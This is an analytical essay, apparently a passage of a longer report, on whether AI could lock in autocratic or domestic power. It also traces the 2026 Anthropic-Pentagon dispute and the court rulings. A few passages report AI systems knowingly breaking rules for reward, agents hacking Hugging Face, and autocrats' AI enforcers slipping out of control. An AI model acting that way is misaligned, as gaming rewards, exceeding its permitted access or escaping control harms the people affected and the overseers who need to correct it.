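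A note in Russell's handwriting, listed in BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of his archive, describes the dispute as being about whether exterminating mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory. Hook rejected that choice, writing in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a *Partisan Review* symposium, that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He also doubted that surrender would save anyone, since the West could end up "both Red and Dead" if Communist China fought the Kremlin once it had nuclear weapons of its own (Hook 1962).

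Hook had three reasons to doubt that a resistance movement could overthrow a communist world government. People who resisted Hitler could count on other countries that were still free or hostile to him, but a world government would leave no such countries. A communist dictatorship also organises its own underground to find and destroy its opponents. A government with the only nuclear weapons could also threaten to annihilate any community that sheltered resisters. Hook expected the people who had urged the West to disarm to make the same argument again, and ask the resisters to give themselves up to save women and children.

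The Soviet Union collapsed 33 years after the debate, without a nuclear war. Russell was right that communist rule there would pass, and Hook was right that the West could stay armed and avoid nuclear war. But the collapse doesn't test Russell's claim about a world empire, because the Soviet Union never had one. It fell while its citizens could compare their lives with life in richer and freer countries. Hook thought a resistance under a world empire would have no such countries outside it.

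### How AI might change the answer

AI threatens Russell's optimism, which relied on secret police being too few to watch everyone. People who fear that AI would remove this limit speak of lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. To lock in its victory over other countries, an autocracy would have to gain a lead that no rival could close, and its rulers would have to keep power at home.

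The lead might come from AI that does AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By contrast, the computing used to train the leading AI models grows about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms make that computing about three times as effective, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three (an informal estimate by Anthropic). Together these come to more than thirtyfold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow very quickly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

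Faster economic growth could then widen a small lead. Suppose the leading country's economy takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because AI and robots build more AI and robots. A rival follows the same path, always six months behind. After 18 months the leader's economy is twice as large as the rival's, and after 22 and a half months it is almost five times as large. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader's economy would stay about 1.4 times as large as the rival's.

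Even with an economy five times larger, a country can't dictate terms to a rival that can destroy its cities. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's worry that AI could find nuclear submarines, and adds that it might attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A country that lost its nuclear deterrent this way would have little left to resist with.

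The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), identified two main weaknesses in totalitarian regimes' hold on power at home. The first is that leaders die, and their successors may believe less in the ideology. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let private business return after Mao died. The second is that freer countries show people they could live differently. Caplan thought that better surveillance and longer lives for leaders might remove the first weakness, and that a world government might remove the second. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

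Caplan wrote before AI could do a policeman's job. Amodei warns that the machines that would make a coup easier in a democracy would also free an established autocrat from relying on people who might refuse his orders.

AI might also solve the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a ruler could train AI systems to hold his values and store copies of them in many places. The systems could check one another and repair any copy that had changed. Because they would reason as the ruler did, they could work out after his death what he would have thought of a new problem, which no one can do from a written constitution alone. They think that institutions run by such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, though they claim only that this would be feasible. It would require AI that reliably does what its makers want,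 and enough military and economic power to deal with any outside threat.

### Whether a lead would last

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. The research institute Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates put it at six to nine months and at two to three months. These estimates all compare models that outsiders can test, so they don't measure how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

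At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, each year brings ten years of ordinary progress. A seven-month lead would equal almost six years of technology, and a lead of two or three months would equal about two years. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead, the Gulf War, involved a gap of 20 to 30 years. To match that gap at this pace, a country would have to be two or three years ahead, which neither the United States nor China now is. But progress could speed up more than tenfold, or the leader could keep its discoveries to itself and widen its lead.

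More than half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues, who report the survey, also report the sceptics' reply that progress could be slower because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. An AI might design a better submarine detector in a week, but the navy would still have to build thousands of them and put them in the sea.

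Rivals can also steal the technology, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The history of the atomic bomb supports this view. The Soviet Union stole the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and used it for its own first bomb, which it tested in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected.

Theft would help less in a race where AI does the research. If Chinese spies copied the best American model today, both countries would have equally good AI researchers, but the United States, with about seven times the computing capacity, could run about seven times as many of them. Spies can steal the design of a chip factory, but building the factory takes years. The lead in computing capacity protects the United States for now, but it would protect China if China's huge lead in building power plants allowed it to overtake the United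 States in computing.

Experts disagree about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the defender could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation thinks AI may help a country hide and deceive as much as it helps its enemy search.

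The attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose ten American submarines with nuclear missiles are at sea, and China has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one in a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent, and one submarine could destroy dozens of cities. If China has a 99.9 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 1 per cent. This assumes that each submarine escapes or sinks independently of the others. If AI could find a cyberattack that stopped orders from reaching any of them, the attacker would have a much better chance of success.

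Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. They suggest that when we speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power, we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison makes it hard to rule anything out, but gives no reason to expect success. Fearon's view fits the known physics and engineering better. A lead that left both deterrents in place could still make the loser poorer and weaker for a long time, but would be unlikely to put it under foreign rule.

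### Whether a ruler would keep power

Most autocracies have not lasted long. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Military regimes lasted less than ten years on average, personal dictatorships somewhat more than ten, and regimes run by a dominant party about 25. China's Communist Party belongs to the longest-lasting type and has now ruled for 77 years, three years longer than the Soviet communists did.

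These figures support Russell's view, but the same research shows that about half of all changes of autocratic regime brought in another autocracy. Autocracies have also become more durable. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported in 2020 that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years since then. They attribute part of the change to digital repression, though dictators have also learned to hold elections they can't lose.

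If a regime has a 4 per cent chance of falling in any year, it will last 25 years on average and has less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving a century. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.4 per cent would raise that chance to 67 per cent. To have a 67 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, the regime would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.04 per cent. So AI could make autocracies far more durable than any in the data without making them close to permanent.

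Members of their own regimes have overthrown more dictators than popular uprisings have. Milan Svolik counted 303 autocratic leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Machine soldiers and police that never defect would therefore protect a dictator from coups as well as uprisings. He would still depend on the people who maintained and commanded the machines, and they might want power themselves.

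The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million Chinese government purchasing contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, since places with more unrest bought more of it. People protest more when the weather is good, and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good weather produced less additional unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition.

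This is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest, but not that it keeps the Party in power. The count of unrest comes from news reports, which censorship affects, and none of these protests was close to overthrowing the government. The cameras also didn't prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid-19 restrictions after a deadly fire in Ürümqi. Police later used phone and camera data to trace some of the protesters. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks.

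AI might even make a dictator's judgement worse. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that people who live in fear hide what they think, so an AI that learns from their words will tell the ruler what he wants to hear. A democracy corrects some of its errors through elections and a free press. Without these, an autocrat may have no independent way to check what the AI tells him.

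But a misinformed regime can survive terrible mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Chinese officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. Surveillance might also make a regime better informed, because a government that uses AI to monitor what people buy, read and say at home doesn't have to rely on what they say in public.

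The autocrat also might not control his own AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is starting to act in ways the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. One of his examples is software agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own money. He thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies, much as even the most autocratic government can't stop pollution from blowing across its borders.

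His argument is about the law, but a dictator can cut the power to a data centre without deciding which law it broke. Veitch is more persuasive about dependence. A state that runs its police, taxes and army on AI can't easily switch it off. Rendall and colleagues add that current systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, and cite the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. An autocrat whose AI enforcers behaved like that might lose power to them. That may not help his subjects, since rule by uncontrolled AI could also be permanent.

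### The symmetry

Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. Their point applies to damage short of dictatorship too, because AI enforcers would obey an elected president as reliably as they would obey a dictator.

| What makes power last | After an autocrat wins | After a democracy damages itself to win |
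|---|---|---|
| Enforcers who never defect | No soldier refuses to fire on a crowd | No official refuses an illegal order or leaks it |
| Total surveillance | Police find dissidents before they organise | Agencies can find reporters' sources and opponents' secrets |
| Values preserved in machines | The ruler's aims survive him | Emergency rules survive the people who wrote them |
| No outside rival | Nobody shelters exiles or arms rebels | Nobody strong enough can embarrass the winner or press it to reform |

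Rivals have helped democracies reform, so the last row may be fairer than it seems, even though democracies are supposed to reform themselves. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because segregation provided material for communist propaganda, and the Court did so in 1954. A United States with no serious rival would have one less reason to listen to its critics.

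The symmetry strengthens premise 4, that the damage lasts. Wartime censorship ended in 1945, and Congress reined in the FBI in the 1970s, but these corrections depended on people who could leak, refuse, sue or vote, and they took time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that elections and other institutions run on fixed schedules, so they fall behind when technology speeds up. At ten times the usual pace, 20 years of technological progress would happen between one congressional election and the next.

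The symmetry also strengthens the case for racing, because a permanent defeat is worse than a temporary one. To see how the two effects compare, suppose that defeat would cost *L* a year for *N* years, and that the measures would cost *D* a year for *M* years after a victory. If the measures raise the chance of winning from *p* to *q*, they are worth adopting when

(*q* − *p*) × *L* × *N* > *q* × *D* × *M*.

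If defeat and damage last equally long, *N* equals *M* and they cancel. The number of years then raises the stakes but does not change whether the measures are worth adopting, even if both defeat and damage are permanent. If the measures raise the chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent, they are worth adopting only if a year of damage is less than a fifth as bad as a year of defeat, which restates the result of the earlier comparison.

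Duration matters when either defeat or the damage from the measures would be permanent, but not both. If defeat would last 200 years and the damage 20, the measures are worth adopting even if a year of damage is as bad as a year of defeat. If those durations were reversed, the measures would be worth adopting only if a year of damage were less than a fiftieth as bad as a year of defeat.

Defenders of the race sometimes argue that a Chinese victory would last forever because AI would make rulers impossible to remove, but that American emergency measures would end because Americans could remove rulers who kept them. Both claims can be true only if some difference between the two countries would survive the arrival of such powerful AI.

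### What could break the symmetry

The most obvious difference is where each country starts. China's Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so it could automate its rule without first defeating anyone. To do the same, an American president would have to overcome judges, state governors, an opposition party and several rival AI companies. Even a damaged democracy may keep enough of these checks to repair the rest. But racing can weaken them by bringing secrecy and central control.

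Another difference is that an American president has to leave after two terms, whereas China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. A new president from the other party has a reason to dismantle a system that spied on her supporters, but also a reason to keep it and use it against her opponents. For decades, presidents of both parties have renewed national emergencies declared by presidents of the other.

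A democracy may also depend on other democracies. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, with machines that only one Dutch company can make. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Allies could then withhold chips to put pressure on an American government that stopped holding fair elections. This would work only until that government had all the chips it needed, and a government determined to win alone would try to reduce its dependence on allies.

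The critics of racing have a stronger case if AI falls somewhat short of making rulers impossible to remove, because domestic repression could then outlast foreign rule. Russell doubted that the Soviet Union could hold down a hostile America, and a Chinese government would face the same task from across the Pacific. An American government that abused AI would already have its citizens' tax records, the loyalty of many of them and a legal claim to their obedience.

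Whether a measure would become permanent also depends on what kind it is. When a company guards its model weights, the government gains no power over voters, so a decisive advantage would do little to make that measure permanent. An automated police force that obeys only the president, by contrast, would itself help make his power last. The time to prevent it is before victory, while Congress can still refuse to pay for it and people still do most of the work the machines would take over.

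## Racing within limits, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some supporters of the race want to rule out its worst methods before anyone wins. They think a democracy should compete hard on chips, models and weapons but refuse any measure that would free its government from control by voters and courts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of this middle position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Within weeks, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits of this kind.

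### Amodei's rule

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He thinks democracies can resist autocracies only by matching and outclassing their armed forces. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential user of AI and opposes selling it advanced chips or the tools to make them.

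Amodei puts democracies with powerful AI second on his list of dangers. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy's soldiers and spies from turning on its own people, but he fears that AI could get around these safeguards because so few people are needed to operate it. He compares a well-armed democracy to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it.

He applies the rule to four uses of AI:

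| Use | What Amodei fears | What he would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | AI reads everyone's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government | Nothing |
| Mass propaganda | AI agents get to know people over years and shape their opinions | Nothing |
| Fully autonomous weapons | A few people command a drone army that could follow every citizen | Defensive uses, with great caution |
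| Strategic advice | A "virtual Bismarck" helps a leader seize power | Defensive uses, with close scrutiny |

Amodei doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, because drones have been vital to Ukraine's defence and would probably be vital to Taiwan's. He mainly worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to help oversee these weapons.

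Amodei also thinks the law has fallen behind the technology. The US government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution, and AI could then estimate how loyal each citizen was. He would support a new civil liberties law, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was already a defence supplier. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and that the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

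In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a memo telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster, he also required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's two exclusions only partly match the two uses that Amodei's essay forbids. Both lists include surveillance, but propaganda played no part in the dispute, and the essay allows autonomous weapons under safeguards. Anthropic excluded these weapons from the contract because it thought Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Its objection to surveillance was closer to the essay's. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes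 possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department objected to letting a supplier set the limits.

Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. An Anthropic executive later asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told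 the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

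Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

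### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the laws and Pentagon policies cited in the contract, along with its technical safeguards, would prevent the uses Anthropic feared. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

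xAI, Google and the other companies that agreed to classified work probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form, since Hegseth's memo required it, but their full contracts are not public.

A contract that only refers to existing law gives less protection than one with its own ban. If Congress loosened the surveillance laws, or government lawyers found a new way to read them, the supplier would have agreed in advance to whatever became lawful. Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed the same until the company changed them. People who distrust the government would see that as an advantage, but not those who think elected officials should be able to change the rules.

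### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts review designations under the two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's orders on 26 March while the case continued, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

Lin ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress meant the law to cover hidden attacks, and that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms.

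The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. But once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot monitor its use, change it or shut it down. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a later version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do this with an update, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

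Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and in a four-page risk assessment, Michael complained of its hostility in the press. A day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

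The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin ruled for the government on some claims, including Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

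### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the designation under Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran.

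On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review, the majority took "manipulate" in its plain sense, which requires no bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were "noble", but he thought they made no difference.

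The majority also considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail in battle. Claude's restrictions had already stopped some government users from completing tasks, though Lin found that the one documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Although Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, it could train the next one to enforce the company's terms.

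Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". (In the same way, a sign that bans "knives, guns or other objects" from a courtroom does not ban handbags.) She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful terms that the secretary disliked.

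| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns hostile acts | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it matter that the Pentagon skipped required steps? | Yes | No, it would have decided the same way |
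| Did a milder measure have to come first? | Yes, and the Pentagon showed no sign of considering one | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The two results are compatible because the laws use different words. But the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin took the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic as a sign that officials did not believe their own warnings about sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that a department bent on retaliation would not have kept seeking a deal with a company that had campaigned for AI safety for years. The talks alone can't establish the motive, because the Pentagon could have badly wanted Anthropic's product and still been angry with the company.

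The majority has a good textual point, because Congress wrote "adversary" into one law and "any person" into the other. The majority's reading is also very broad, and National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

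### Since September

Lin's order still blocks the broader measures against Anthropic, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

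Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. They claim that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

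On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is a much wider ban than the two exclusions in the court record, and RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit case lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

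The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, according to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case is democratic as well as military. Voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress makes the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Critics who fear unaccountable power should be uneasy about letting a private company decide what an army may do. Suppose a ship relies on an AI system to shoot down drones that arrive too fast for its crew to approve each shot. If the supplier had trained the system never to fire without a person's approval, and the crew couldn't get an exception during the attack, sailors could die because of a company's policy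 even though the law allowed them to defend themselves.

Anthropic argues that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. The unsettled law on buying location records is one example. The executive also interprets the law for itself, sometimes in secret, as it did when the NSA collected phone records under Section 215. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses cannot know what government lawyers will later approve. The supplier may also understand its model's failings better than the customer does.

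Anthropic has an interest in the dispute. It competes with OpenAI, Google and others for government work, and says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It also gains customers and recruits from a reputation for restraint, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. The chip controls Amodei wants would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Pentagon has an interest too, since officials gain freedom of action whenever they can present a limit as a danger to troops.

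The government is right that a supplier should not command the armed forces, but Anthropic had no power to do so. Its terms were a contractual limit that it could not enforce on a running system. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic had no veto if the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. This argument would be weaker if only two or three companies made the best models and all of them refused, because together they would then decide what the armed forces could do.

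Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but they disagree about whether it may also label a supplier a security threat for refusing its terms. If Lin is right about the motive, the government punished a critic, which is the kind of damage to free institutions that premise 3 describes, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, the government made a harsh but lawful purchasing decision.

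The dispute gives premise 2 limited support. It is the clearest recent case of a government pressing an AI company to change what its product may do. But officials defended their actions mainly by citing the chain of command and reliability in battle, and the United States was then at war with Iran, not China. Competition with China may have made officials more impatient, though the court record doesn't show that it did.

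### How well the rule holds up

Amodei's phrase "more like" is vague, since a democracy can resemble an autocracy in its tools, its targets, its lack of checks or its ends. His choices fit a rule about targets and checks better than one about tools. He rules out uses aimed at a government's own people, and he worries about weapons when too few people could stop their misuse. But he allows autonomous weapons and AI strategists, which a rule against using the same tools as an autocracy would forbid.

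Even on that reading, some cases remain hard. If Claude helped to capture Maduro, it helped a democracy seize a foreign leader by force. Critics of American foreign policy might say that attacking weaker countries makes a democracy resemble its adversaries. The contract's ban on "mass" surveillance also leaves a gap. An agency might use AI to search the location records of all 300 employees of a laboratory to find one spy. The agency would be watching far fewer people than the whole country, but nearly all of them would be innocent.

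The rule also covers only part of premise 2, because it mostly concerns how a government uses AI, not how the government acquires it. A government could merge the leading laboratories into one secret project without spying on anyone or spreading propaganda. Amodei wants outsiders to watch AI companies and their ties to the government, but his rule does not specify when secrecy or state direction has gone too far.

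If one company refuses, the work may also move to another. Suppose the Pentagon needs only one of five capable suppliers, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 8 per cent. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public and was followed by OpenAI's added ban on domestic surveillance, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted.

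The September ruling could make refusal even harder. On the majority's reading, a developer that trained a model to reject plainly illegal orders might also be "manipulating" it. A secretary who wanted fully obedient systems could try to exclude that developer as a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to show a danger to national security, but the D.C. Circuit deferred considerably to Hegseth's judgement on this.

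Critics who want to stop the race object that Amodei's rule keeps the competition that tempts officials to loosen limits, because it asks democracies to outclass autocracies in military AI. Anthropic supplied the armed forces because it wanted democracies to stay ahead, and once the armed forces relied on Claude, the Pentagon had more reason to demand unrestricted use of it. Amodei can reply that autocracies would keep going if democracies stopped alone, and that he has since called, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for everyone to slow down. This reply is reasonable if China would not stop too, but it doesn't make the limits easier to keep.

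Limits written into law would be stronger than limits in one company's contract. If Congress barred agencies from using AI to build files on Americans not suspected of a crime, the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers. A law would also answer the government's complaint that unelected executives are making the rules. But Congress would have to pass it while officials warned that it would help China, and the president could veto it.
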